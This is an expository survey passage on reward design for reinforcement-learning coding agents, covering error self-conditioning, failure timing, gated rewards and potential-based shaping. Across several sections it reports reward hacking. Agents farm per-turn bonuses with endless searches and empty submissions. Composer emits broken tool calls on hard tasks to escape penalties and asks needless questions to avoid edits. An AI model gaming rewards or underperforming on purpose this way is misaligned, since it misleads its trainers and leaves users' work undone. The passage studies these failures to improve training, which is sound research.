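To test whether errors themselves cause further errors, Sinha and colleagues used a task that was easy apart from its length. The model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and on each turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Most models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

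Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, so the length of the history could not be the whole explanation. They call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models handled long error-free histories better, but errors still lowered their accuracy.

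Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing their earlier reasoning reduced the influence of earlier turns. Most coding agents now use reasoning models, so plain imitation of past errors may be a smaller problem for them than the original result implies.

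*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that, in some settings, earlier mistakes can still lead a model into error, even on problems where it was initially confident. On spatial reasoning problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy without earlier mistakes in the context only weakly predicted its accuracy with them (rank correlation 0.13). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.52.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. It also cites a model that Yang fitted to SWE-bench Verified data. In that model, the error rate is 7.1 times as high when a failed attempt stays in the context as when the agent starts with a clean context. Treating retries as independent would overstate the chance of at least one success in three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

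Deleting the mistakes from the agent's context also deletes what the agent learned from them, and it leaves the environment unchanged. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), whose title gives its main result, points out that experiments with invented histories and no environment can't detect the problem of an unchanged environment. In the date library, removing steps 4 to 8 from the context would leave the special case in `add_months`. The agent would then find code it didn't remember writing, and might well take it for part of the original design.

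### When a run goes wrong and when it shows

Studies of failed runs put the damaging error early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, analysed 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out from a command line. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people checked each one. They marked three points in each run:

- The decisive error, which determined the eventual failure, had occurred by step 7 in half of the runs.
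- The point after which the agent never recovered came around step 12.
- The first visible sign of failure came around step 16.

A typical agent in this study therefore had about five steps to correct itself, and the evidence appeared about four steps too late. All three points were identified in hindsight, and "never recovered" doesn't mean that recovery was impossible. Because the sample contains only failures, it leaves out runs in which the agent fixed an equally serious early error.

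*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer delay in multi-agent systems, most of which answered questions. The study used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between error and symptom was 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, that would mean an error at step 9 that surfaced around step 42. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

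In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, problems built up gradually, with no single decisive mistake. The typical point of failure depends on the agent's tools. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* reports that when Mistral Medium 3.5 had only a command line, the share of its unresolved runs that failed to find the right file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%.

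Visible errors are a poor guide to the damaging ones. In *Beyond Final Code*, Chen, Ma and Jiang (2025) counted the Python errors that appeared in 3,977 runs of eight agents on SWE-bench Verified, all from January 2025 or earlier. Agents resolved 54.6% of tasks when they met at least one error and 54.4% when they met none. The rate was highest, at 58.6%, with one or two errors, and fell to 22.6% with more than twenty. Harder tasks probably produce more errors, so the decline doesn't show that the errors caused the failures.

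Chen, Ma and Jiang also compared the errors during each run with the errors in the final tests. Of 1,832 unresolved attempts, 1,521 had a parsing or runtime error in the final test log, but they found only 51 cases in which an error had already appeared while the agent was working. The agents had mostly dealt with the errors they saw and failed because of others that appeared only in the final tests. A step reward for running without errors would have done little to prevent these failures.

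In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence about wrong diagnoses in repository repair. They collected 400 runs by four reasoning models on SWE-bench Pro and used language models to extract and check factual claims in the agents' reasoning about how the code works, what the task requires, or what a fix would achieve. An average run contained 191 such claims, and at least 9.6% were false. In one case, the agent believed the code already handled every numbered email field, when it handled only the first two. The agent followed a sensible procedure throughout but submitted an incorrect patch.

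Two thirds of the incorrect patches, 127 of 188, had a defect that the researchers could trace to a false claim. To check the connection, they replayed runs with the claim corrected just before submission, and the agent fixed the linked defect 89.0% of the time. So most of these errors were still easy to repair at that point, but the agents had no reason to return to them. Correcting all such claims resolved only 11.7% of the failed tasks, because many patches had other defects.

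However, false claims were almost as common in runs that resolved the issue, appearing in 96.7% of them, and only about one in 26 of the false claims in failed runs led to a defect. An average run contains about 18 false claims, and a scorer that penalised each one would mostly penalise harmless mistakes. A false claim may be harmless because the agent corrects it later or writes a patch that doesn't depend on it.

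### Training can improve recovery more than single steps

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward might improve every step a little, or it might mainly teach an agent to recover from errors. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training to test this. Their main step-by-step comparison used the small model Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO.

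In the coding task, the model solved self-contained programming problems in up to ten turns. On each turn it submitted a whole program, saw feedback from unit tests, and could revise the program on the next turn. Unlike in repository repair, it had no repository to search and no files to choose between. The second task was FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid to reach a goal.

Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained models in the same states and sampled 16 actions from each. For the coding task, they scored each action by the share of the official unit tests that the submitted program passed. For FrozenLake, they could calculate the exact value of every move. They then repeated the comparison in states where they had deliberately introduced an error.

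| | Coding | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| States in which the trained model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, after an injected error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Trained model's success when continuing after an injected error | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| Untrained model's success when continuing after an injected error | 22.9% | 38.6% |

After an error, the trained model usually took better actions than the untrained model, and it went on to succeed more often. In ordinary states, its actions were no better and perhaps slightly worse.

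The same divergence appeared during training. On the coding task, the average trajectory reward rose by 0.331 while the average step reward fell by 0.097. A developer who watched only the step reward would have concluded that training was making the model worse. However, Zhu and colleagues measured the step reward on a fixed set of 512 states from the untrained model's runs, and the trained model may have been less suited to states it would seldom reach.

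Recovering from an error uses up turns, so the trained model needed enough turns to benefit from being able to recover. When Zhu and colleagues allowed a quarter of the usual number of turns, the trained model solved 29.2% of the coding problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model. With all ten turns, the trained model solved 59.0% and the untrained model solved 48.3%.

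Unlike a misdiagnosis, the injected errors show up immediately in test feedback. To create them in the coding task, Zhu and colleagues had a smaller model alter a program until it passed fewer tests. They call the resulting states proxies for real error states. The agent in the date library sees every test it runs pass, so better recovery from visible failures might not help it at all.

Better recovery doesn't have to make single steps worse, either. Zhu and colleagues also trained models using a method they call BudgetMix, in which the turn limit varies from task to task. The step reward then stayed level or rose slightly, and with GRPO the model solved 38.1% of the coding problems with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them. Training used the same reward as before, so the improvement didn't require scoring single steps.

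Accurate step rewards also helped on FrozenLake, where rewarding moves by their exact value made the model more reliable under tight turn limits. On a tool-use benchmark, where nobody can calculate exact values, two training methods that estimate credit for single steps performed about as well as GRPO.

### What a short history leaves out

A scorer can only use the information it receives. The process reward model in SWE-Shepherd, for example, receives only the recent part of the agent's history. If that part is identical in two runs, the model must give them the same score, even if one is about to succeed and the other is bound to fail.

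Suppose the window shows an agent running a test for January 31, and the test passes. In some runs the agent fixed `clamp_day` twenty steps earlier, and 90% of those runs resolve the issue. In others it patched `add_months`, and none of those runs do. If the two kinds of run are equally common, the most accurate score for this window is the average, 45%, which is off by 45 percentage points for both kinds. More training data would bring the scorer closer to 45% but wouldn't help it tell the two cases apart. It could do that if it were also shown the current patch.

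The issue text can help a scorer catch some of these failures. In the last sentence, the user reports that recurring monthly dates look wrong too, so a scorer that could see the whole patch might notice that nothing in it affects `monthly_series`. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish failures that are visible in an agent's behaviour from failures that an observer can recognise only by comparing the run with the requirements. The date example is of the second kind, since nothing about the agent's behaviour looks wrong.

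A scorer can miss an early error even when the history it sees includes it. Rahman and colleagues gave whole trajectories to six language models and asked them to find the first mistake. On failed SWE-bench runs, the models identified the exact step between 7.2% and 26.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 most often came within three steps, doing so in 48.7% of runs. Newer models may do better.

Early errors are especially hard to find. *TrajAudit* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing failed runs of coding agents, reports an accuracy of 19% to 26% when the decisive error fell in the first fifth of the run and 54% to 57% when it fell near the middle. If an agent starts with a flawed plan, there is no earlier good work to compare it with. When the tool chose the wrong step, its choice was too late 81% of the time, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. A step reward based on such a diagnosis would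 often penalise the step where the problem became visible rather than the decision that caused it.

When a step's benefit depends on what the agent does next, even a complete history isn't enough to determine the step's value. When the agent changes `clamp_day` to require a year, 40 tests fail, and the value of the change depends on whether the agent then updates both callers. A strong agent nearly always will, while a weak one may see the failures and undo the edit. The same edit after the same history therefore deserves a high score for the strong agent and a low score for the weak one.

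## Bonuses for activity and how agents exploit them

The true value of a step is hard to judge, so developers often fall back on rule-based bonuses, such as a reward for every tool call that runs without an error. These bonuses take little compute and are hard to dispute. But an agent can collect them on every turn without fixing anything, and if the total is large enough, training will reinforce this behaviour.

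### Paid by the turn

In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to resolve GitHub issues. They first fine-tuned it on about 3,000 trajectories from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then trained it with GRPO for 100 updates on 457 tasks. The agent had a shell, a file editor, web search and a submit tool, and could take at most 15 turns.

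On each turn, the agent earned 0.1 for writing its action in the right format and another 0.1 if the tool ran successfully. It also earned 0.2 for choosing the shell, the editor or the submit tool, or 0.1 for choosing web search. At the end came an outcome reward:

- −2 if the agent never submitted
- −1 if it submitted without changing the code
- 0 if its patch failed the tests
- 10 if it resolved the issue

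A resolved issue is therefore worth as much as 25 turns of bonuses. The totals below assume an agent that makes no tool errors and doesn't search the web.

| What the agent does | Step rewards | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches files for 15 turns and never submits | 6.0 | −2 | 4.0 |
| Submits a failed patch on turn 6 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Resolves the issue on turn 6 | 2.4 | 10 | 12.4 |
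| Searches for 14 turns, then submits without an edit | 6.0 | −1 | 5.0 |
| Makes a pointless edit, searches, and submits on turn 15 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

A six-turn attempt that succeeds with probability p earns an average reward of 2.4 + 10p. This is more than the 4.0 for endless searching only if p is above 16%. Before reinforcement learning began, the model resolved only 0.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, so trying to fix the bug would have earned less on average than searching.

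When activity earns a bonus, GRPO can strongly reinforce searching over trying a fix. Suppose that three attempts in a group search for 15 turns without submitting a patch, and the fourth submits a failed patch on turn 6. The mean reward is 3.6 and the standard deviation is 0.69, so every step of the three searches gets an advantage of +0.58, and every step of the attempt that submitted a patch gets −1.73.

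The same rewards would do less harm to a better agent. DeepSeek-V3 resolved 16.4% of the issues in this environment, which is almost exactly the success rate at which a six-turn attempt breaks even.

When Sun and colleagues simply added these rewards together, the total reward rose throughout training while the outcome reward fell. The share of runs with a submission dropped from 47.6% to 19.4% after 25 updates and to 1.4% after 100. By then the agent changed the code before submitting in only 0.2% of runs, and it resolved no tasks.

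Instead, it searched and ran other commands that are easy to get right but change nothing. In many runs it called grep, a command that finds text in files, repeatedly until its turns ran out. On one issue in astropy, an astronomy library, it spent its first nine turns searching for files and viewing them, even though the issue text already named the faulty module. On another issue it listed directories and installed packages and printed environment settings.

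The agent didn't find the best exploit. The table shows that it could have earned 5.0 or 6.0 by submitting on the last turn. Submitting ends the run, which gives up 0.4 for every remaining turn. A failed patch earns more than endless searching only if the agent submits it after turn 10, and an empty submission does so only from turn 13. If the agent mostly submitted earlier than that, training would have made submitting rarer overall, probably even on the last turn, when it would have increased the agent's reward.

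### What gating fixed

Sun and colleagues' remedy, gated reward accumulation (G-RA), gives the agent step rewards only if the final result reaches a set threshold. In their main experiment the threshold was 0, so the agent had to submit a patch that changed something. One equation in the paper implies that a failed patch, which scores exactly 0, receives no step rewards, but the text and the other experiments imply that it does. Endless searching now receives −2, while a failed six-turn attempt still receives 2.4.

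The collapse disappeared. "With an edit" in the table means that the agent changed the code before it submitted.

| GRPO updates | Plain sum: submitted | Plain sum: with an edit | Gated: submitted | Gated: with an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 19.6% | 47.6% | 19.6% |
| 25 | 19.4% | 6.6% | 67.0% | 23.8% |
| 50 | 12.4% | 4.6% | 79.0% | 22.2% |
| 75 | 9.0% | 4.0% | 93.8% | 22.4% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 80.6% | 17.2% |

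After 75 updates, the agent submitted in 93.8% of runs but had edited the code in only 22.4%, so it submitted an unchanged repository in about 71% of runs, up from 28% before reinforcement learning. An empty submission scores −1 instead of −2, and this difference accounts for most of the improvement in reward. The resolved rate stayed at 0.2% throughout, and by the last update the agent was editing the code less often than at the start.

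The results were somewhat better on 50 tasks about Linux kernel crashes, where the share of runs with an edit rose from 12% to 42% after 75 updates. The agent resolved none of those tasks before or after training. So gating kept the bonuses from ruining the agent, but results from a model this weak don't show whether the bonuses would help a stronger one fix more bugs.

Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold.

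| Threshold | When the step rewards count | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Always | Submissions and edits fell to zero after 75 updates |
| −1 | The agent submits anything | Faster improvement than with a threshold of 10 |
| 0 | The agent submits a change | The gated results above |
| 10 | The agent resolves the issue | Slow improvement |

With a threshold of 10, this agent almost never received a step reward but still improved. The graded outcome reward (−2, −1 or 0) was evidently enough for it to learn to submit, and the bonuses mainly made it learn faster. Sun and colleagues found that lower thresholds also led to collapse more often.

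The threshold is hard to choose because a strict gate brings back the problem that step rewards were meant to solve. If every attempt in a group fails, a strict gate withholds all step rewards, and the failed attempts look identical again. A lenient gate allows step rewards, but it allows them for any attempt that meets its weak condition. In the date library, adding a comment to any file would open a gate set at 0.

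Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, chose the strict kind. Their method, originally called Posterior-GRPO, trains a model to write out its reasoning and then a single program, with no tools and no repository. A second model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1, and the score counts only if the program passes every test:

R = R_format + R_outcome + (R_reasoning if R_outcome = 1, otherwise 0)

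R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout. If the three rewards were added, a wrong program with a perfect reasoning score would earn as much as a correct program with a reasoning score of zero. The gate prevents reasoning from substituting for a correct outcome, so a correct program always earns more than a wrong one in the same layout.

With the gate, GRPO can still learn from a group in which every program is correct, because the reasoning scores can differ, but the gated score adds nothing when every program is wrong. Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward, and it averaged 58.5% across several sets of self-contained programming problems, compared with 54.9% when they trained it on format and test results alone. A gated score can therefore raise success, at least on tasks much shorter than repairing a repository.

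Even a strict gate can favour the wrong policy. Ignoring the format reward, suppose one policy passes the tests half the time and always gets a reasoning score of 1. Its average reward is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. A second policy passes 60% of the time with a reasoning score of 0.4, for an average of 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84. Training would prefer the first policy, which solves fewer problems. The gate ensures that no failed attempt earns the bonus, but the bonus can still outweigh a difference in success rates. (Rewarding only the change in a fixed measure of progress avoids this, by a theorem from 1999.)

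### An agent that had already learned the task

A 2026 student project at Stanford produced a similar collapse in an agent that could do its task, whereas Sun and colleagues' agent could hardly resolve anything.

The students left a 7-billion-parameter coding model unchanged and trained a controller with about 6,700 parameters to direct it. At each step the controller chose one of eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a test, running the tests or stopping. It had 20 steps to repair a short Python program. The outcome reward was 1 if the controller stopped with the visible tests passing, and 0 otherwise.

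To encourage careful checking, the students added eight small rewards and penalties.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Each failing test fixed | +0.05 |
| New valid test | +0.05 |
| New test that catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Stopping without testing | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Too many redundant tests | −0.02 |

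Everything on this list looks reasonable, and a good programmer would score well on it. Four of the five training runs reached a pass rate of 80% to 90% around the ninth update, then collapsed. The fifth never rose above zero. By update 29 all five were at zero, and they stayed there until training ended at update 61. Controllers trained on the outcome alone finished at about 74%.

The actions had readable names, so the students could see what had changed. Running tests made up 31% of these controllers' actions, compared with 8% for controllers whose only extra incentive was a penalty for using many tokens and test runs. Stopping made up 4% instead of 19%, and the average attempt lasted 14.5 steps instead of 5.2. As in Sun and colleagues' experiment, the controllers kept collecting small rewards instead of stopping, which would have let them collect the large one.

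The first version of the reward gave a bonus each time the controller ran tests after an edit, so it could collect more bonuses by running the same tests repeatedly. The students changed it to reward only the first time tests were run after each edit, as in the table, but all five runs still collapsed. The controller could still get other rewards, including those for writing new tests. The students didn't remove the terms one by one, so it's unclear which of them caused the collapse.

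This was a small experiment, with 29 evaluation problems, one set of rewards and a controller that never saw the code. The pass rates during training came from only ten of those problems. We can't infer from this experiment how often a full-sized coding agent would behave this way, but it does show that a controller can succeed early in training and still exploit the rewards later. If the students had stopped at the ninth update, they would have had a working controller in four of the five runs.

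### Avoiding a bad score

An agent can also exploit a reward by doing less. Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, saw this with Composer, a coding model trained partly on real users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can collect responses, update the model and release a new version in about five hours.

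At first, the training system discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. This let Composer avoid the penalty for failing difficult tasks, although the rule seems harmless because a broken call is weak evidence of whether the model can solve the task. Suppose, for illustration, that success earns +1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken tool call removes the example from training and so effectively earns 0, which makes it the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

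Composer began to produce broken calls on hard tasks. Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, but training could produce the habit without any planning by the model. Examples with broken calls were the only ones from hard tasks that never counted against it. The researchers fixed the problem by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Asking is sometimes right, as it would have been if the date issue had not specified what January 31 plus one month should give. But the reward never penalized asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits kept falling. The team noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

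Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in production but also more likely to be caught, because real users complain when the model doesn't help them. That seems right for exploits that users notice. But users can easily mistake a needless, polite question for diligence, and in this case monitoring edit rates revealed the problem.

A reward can push an agent towards too much activity or too little depending on what it leaves out. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, compared three rewards for agents that answer questions by calling tools. Each task consisted of n smaller tasks with known answers. If the agent solved k of them with c tool calls, the three rewards were:

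- recall, k/n, the share of the smaller tasks that it solved
- precision, k/c, the number solved per tool call
- the F1 score, which combines the two and simplifies to 2k/(n + c)

When the reward is based on recall alone, an extra call carries no penalty, so it is worth making however unlikely it is to help. The number of turns rose sharply and training collapsed. With precision alone, an agent that has solved one task with one call already has a perfect score, and further calls can only lower it. The number of turns fell, and training collapsed later. With the F1 score, both the number of turns and training stayed stable.

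The formula shows why the combination works better. Another call raises the expected F1 score only if its chance of solving one more of the smaller tasks is greater than k/(n + c), which is half the current score. An agent that has solved 2 of 4 tasks with 4 calls has a score of 0.5, so it should make another call only if the chance is above 25%. An agent can therefore expect a lower score if it gives up early or calls tools endlessly.

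Tian and colleagues could use this reward because they built their tasks from smaller questions with known answers. A GitHub issue doesn't come with such questions. A developer could count fail-to-pass tests instead, but in the date library that would again reward patching `add_months`.

### When every attempt fails

The best argument for rewarding activity is that an agent may otherwise learn nothing. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, make this precise by writing the total reward as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome reward, Φ is the sum of the step rewards and β sets their weight. The variance of R within a group of attempts is then:

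Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

If all attempts fail or all succeed, the first and last terms are zero, so GRPO can learn only from differences in Φ.

Such groups can produce most of the updates in training. On a set of chained file operations that Li and Shi designed, training with the outcome reward alone drew 65% of its updates from groups in which every attempt failed with the same reward. DAPO, a method that discards uniform groups and samples new ones, lowered this to 54% but had to generate 5.6 times as many attempts. Adding step rewards lowered it to 8% with no extra attempts.

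A weak agent may make no progress on the tests, in which case rewarding progress creates no differences in reward between its attempts. Li and Shi found that two thirds of 48 SWE-bench tasks had only one fail-to-pass test, which leaves no room for partial credit. On the remaining tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model passed none of the fail-to-pass tests in 156 attempts. In contrast, even a weak agent runs a test or edits a file in some attempts and not in others.

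Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model on bug-fixing tasks that it could almost never solve. They added a bonus for running tests and making checkable edits, and a penalty for repeating a failed command or editing without testing. With the outcome reward alone, the agent averaged about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With the added rewards, this rose to 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in the other, and test runs rose to 7.6 and 12.9. Repeated errors and untested edits became rarer, but the success rate stayed at zero.

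Li and Shi acknowledge that part of this improvement was guaranteed, because they rewarded the behaviour that increased. They consider the fall in bad behaviour stronger evidence, but they also trained the agent directly against that behaviour. The experiment shows that step rewards can change an agent's behaviour when the outcome reward can't. Sun and colleagues' agent also became busier, but neither experiment produced any solved tasks, so the success rate can't show whether the new habits were useful.

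The argument is stronger for behaviour that matters in its own right. On Terminal-Bench, Li and Shi penalized a 4-billion-parameter agent for destructive commands such as deleting a directory or dropping a database. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The success rate was 9.7%, compared with 12.2% without the penalty, a difference well within the variation between training runs. An outcome reward can't teach an agent to avoid damage that the final tests don't detect.

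Penalties can also cause problems. When Li and Shi trained a model to prove theorems with only a penalty for errors and no reward for success, it stopped making serious attempts, and its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs. They call this the inaction trap, and Composer's unnecessary questions look like a milder form of it. Of the five reward designs they compared, the most consistent gave credit for progress only if the proof eventually succeeded, which is a form of gating.

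Rewarding a good action can't help if the agent never tries it. In another test, the agent had to read a file of access rules before it could write to a protected file, and it never did so by chance. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed. The agent learned the correct sequence from a single demonstration.

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that penalizing malformed actions can keep training stable. Its method gives a coding agent a second attempt after a failed patch, with the patch and the test output as guidance. Whenever the agent writes an invalid tool call or malformed reasoning, training sets that message's advantage to −5, even if the rest of the attempt succeeds. This is a heavy penalty, since GRPO advantages are typically around 1 or 2 in size, but it applies only to the faulty message.

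In one variant, Liufu and colleagues rewarded both attempts based on the result of the last one, so a failed first patch earned full reward if the second patch worked. When they also removed the penalties, the success rate during training fell from 76.6% to 2.3% in three updates. This was a single run, and they removed the penalties only in that variant, which already rewarded some failed patches. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about what the penalties do under a normal reward.

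Penalizing faulty turns affects long runs differently from rewarding good ones. Suppose that Sun and colleagues had deducted 0.4 for each faulty turn instead of adding 0.4 for each good one. An agent that made no mistakes would then get −2 for searching for 15 turns and 0 for submitting a failed patch on turn 6, so it would have no incentive to keep searching. An agent that made many mistakes would have a reason to quit early, whereas a bonus that grows with every turn gives no comparable reason to stop.

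Another option is to use step scores without adding them to the reward at all. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026)

 takes this approach to agents that repair code. It uses a score for each step to decide how strongly that step counts in the update, while the reward for the whole attempt stays the same. *Signal Reshaping* compares two training runs that continued from the same checkpoint. With the step scores, the share of repairs that compiled and did what they should rose from 48% to 53%, and the agent's attempts became shorter. Since the scores only weight the steps within an attempt, the agent can't raise its total reward by taking more of them.

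## Rewarding test progress without changing the goal

Bonuses for activity are easy to exploit because an agent keeps every bonus it collects. A developer can instead reward changes in a measure of progress, so that the agent loses what it gained if it undoes that progress. A theorem from 1999 gives the exact form such a reward must take to leave the best policy unchanged. SWE-MILE applies this idea to coding agents, using the scoring tests as its main measure of progress. It raises the resolved rate, but its formulas differ from the theorem's in ways that let an agent gain from a partial fix.

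### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on part of every lap.

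Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a road that has four positions and a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose a developer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back then give a total of (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so an agent with unlimited time collects more reward by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal.

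The developer can fix this by giving the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and rewarding the change in value. A forward move still earns an extra 3, but a backward move now loses 3. The round trip therefore has a total reward of −2, as it did before the developer added any extra rewards.

### The theorem and its proof

The value attached to a state is its potential, Φ(s). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a step reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

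F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the state before action a, and s′ is the state after it. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and training multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. Ng and colleagues also proved that a step reward without this form will change the best policy in at least some environments.

For a run of N steps, the proof takes a few lines. The discounted step rewards add up to

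[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because s₀ is the state before its first action. If the other term is zero, the step rewards shift every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

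The sum also shows why an agent can't gain shaping reward by going in loops. With γ = 1, if the agent leaves a state s and later returns to it, the shaping rewards it collects in between add up to Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, whatever path it takes.

### Repaying the potential at the end

The last term, γᴺΦ(s_N), needs care in coding tasks, where runs can end in many states. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If γ is 1 and the starting potential is 0, the shaped returns are 1,000 and 110, so training favours the worse ending.

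Setting only the last step reward to zero doesn't help, because the same gap in potential can arise one step earlier. Grześ instead sets the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops, even if it stops only because time is up. That state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it and continue.

In effect, the final step subtracts the step rewards the agent has accumulated. For example, if the potential is 0.15 when an agent submits the partial fix to the date library, the final step reward is 0 − 0.15 = −0.15, and the step rewards for the whole run add up to zero. If the developer applied this subtraction only on submission, an agent could keep its 0.15 by letting its turns run out, much as Sun and colleagues' agent kept its bonuses.

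Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, add a practical rule that the potential should always stay below the reward for reaching the goal. Otherwise the repayment would cancel that reward, and the last step of a successful run would be scored as a loss. With a goal reward of 1, they cap the potential at 0.9.

Researchers do overlook the condition that the final state's potential must be zero. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, checked the theorem in a three-state environment whose last state ends the run. They tried several potentials, some ten to twenty times as large as the ordinary rewards, and the best policy never changed. But their figures imply that the final state kept its potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a best return of 0.71, whereas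 setting the final potential to zero would give −0.1. This happened to do no harm with the potentials they tried, but a potential of −20 in the final state and 0 elsewhere would have made finishing worth −15.3 and standing still forever worth −1, so the best policy would have been never to finish.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) documents a more serious case, in which a published method for turning arbitrary advice into a potential could change the best policy because the proof that it would not had omitted a term.

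### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

Behboudian and colleagues also corrected the flawed method, but the corrected version no longer helped the agent learn faster, even from good advice. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers which policy is best, not how long training takes to find it. According to Hounwanou and colleagues, the worst a poor potential can do is slow learning, but a developer with a fixed budget may then never reach the best policy.

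Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for methods that estimate Q(s, a), the value of each action in each state, adding shaping rewards produces the same updates as adding the potential to the learner's initial estimates. The shaping reward therefore works as a head start, which is useful if the potential is roughly right.

Language models usually learn by other methods, and under one of them, GRPO, exact shaping leaves the goal unchanged but also has no effect on learning. GRPO compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. These attempts all start from the same state, so exact shaping shifts every total by the same −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's mean removes the shift.

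A method could instead credit each step with the rewards from that step onward. With γ = 1 and the repayment at the end, those rewards add up to R − Φ(s_t), where s_t is the state in which the agent chose the step. Subtracting the potential can make the credit less noisy, but the potential is the same for every action available in that state, so it doesn't change the policy update on average. An agent that never succeeds therefore can't learn anything systematic from exact shaping used this way. To learn from failure alone, it needs some reward for things other than success, and then the theorem's guarantee no longer fully applies.

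The theorem also does not protect against a bad outcome reward. If the scoring tests accept a wrong patch, the best policy under those tests may be to write such patches, and it will still be the best policy after shaping.

### How SWE-MILE measures progress

Cui and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem as the inspiration for SWE-MILE, which combines two potentials. Both depend on information the agent doesn't see during the run: the scoring tests and a list of relevant files taken from the developers' patch or the dataset's annotations.

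The navigation potential measures how much of the relevant code the agent has seen. It is the average score across all relevant files, where a file scores 0.2 once its path has appeared in search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. Each file keeps its highest score so far, and failed commands receive no credit.

The verification potential depends on the test results:

Φ_veri = p − 0.1 × [1 if any pass-to-pass test fails] − 0.5b

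Here p is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and b is the share of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. The fixed penalty of 0.1 is there because a task can have hundreds of pass-to-pass tests, and a penalty based only on b would be close to zero for a single broken test.

The overall potential is a weighted sum, and the step reward is the change in it:

Φ = 0.05 Φ_navi + 0.2 Φ_veri

r_t = Φ_t − Φ_t₋₁

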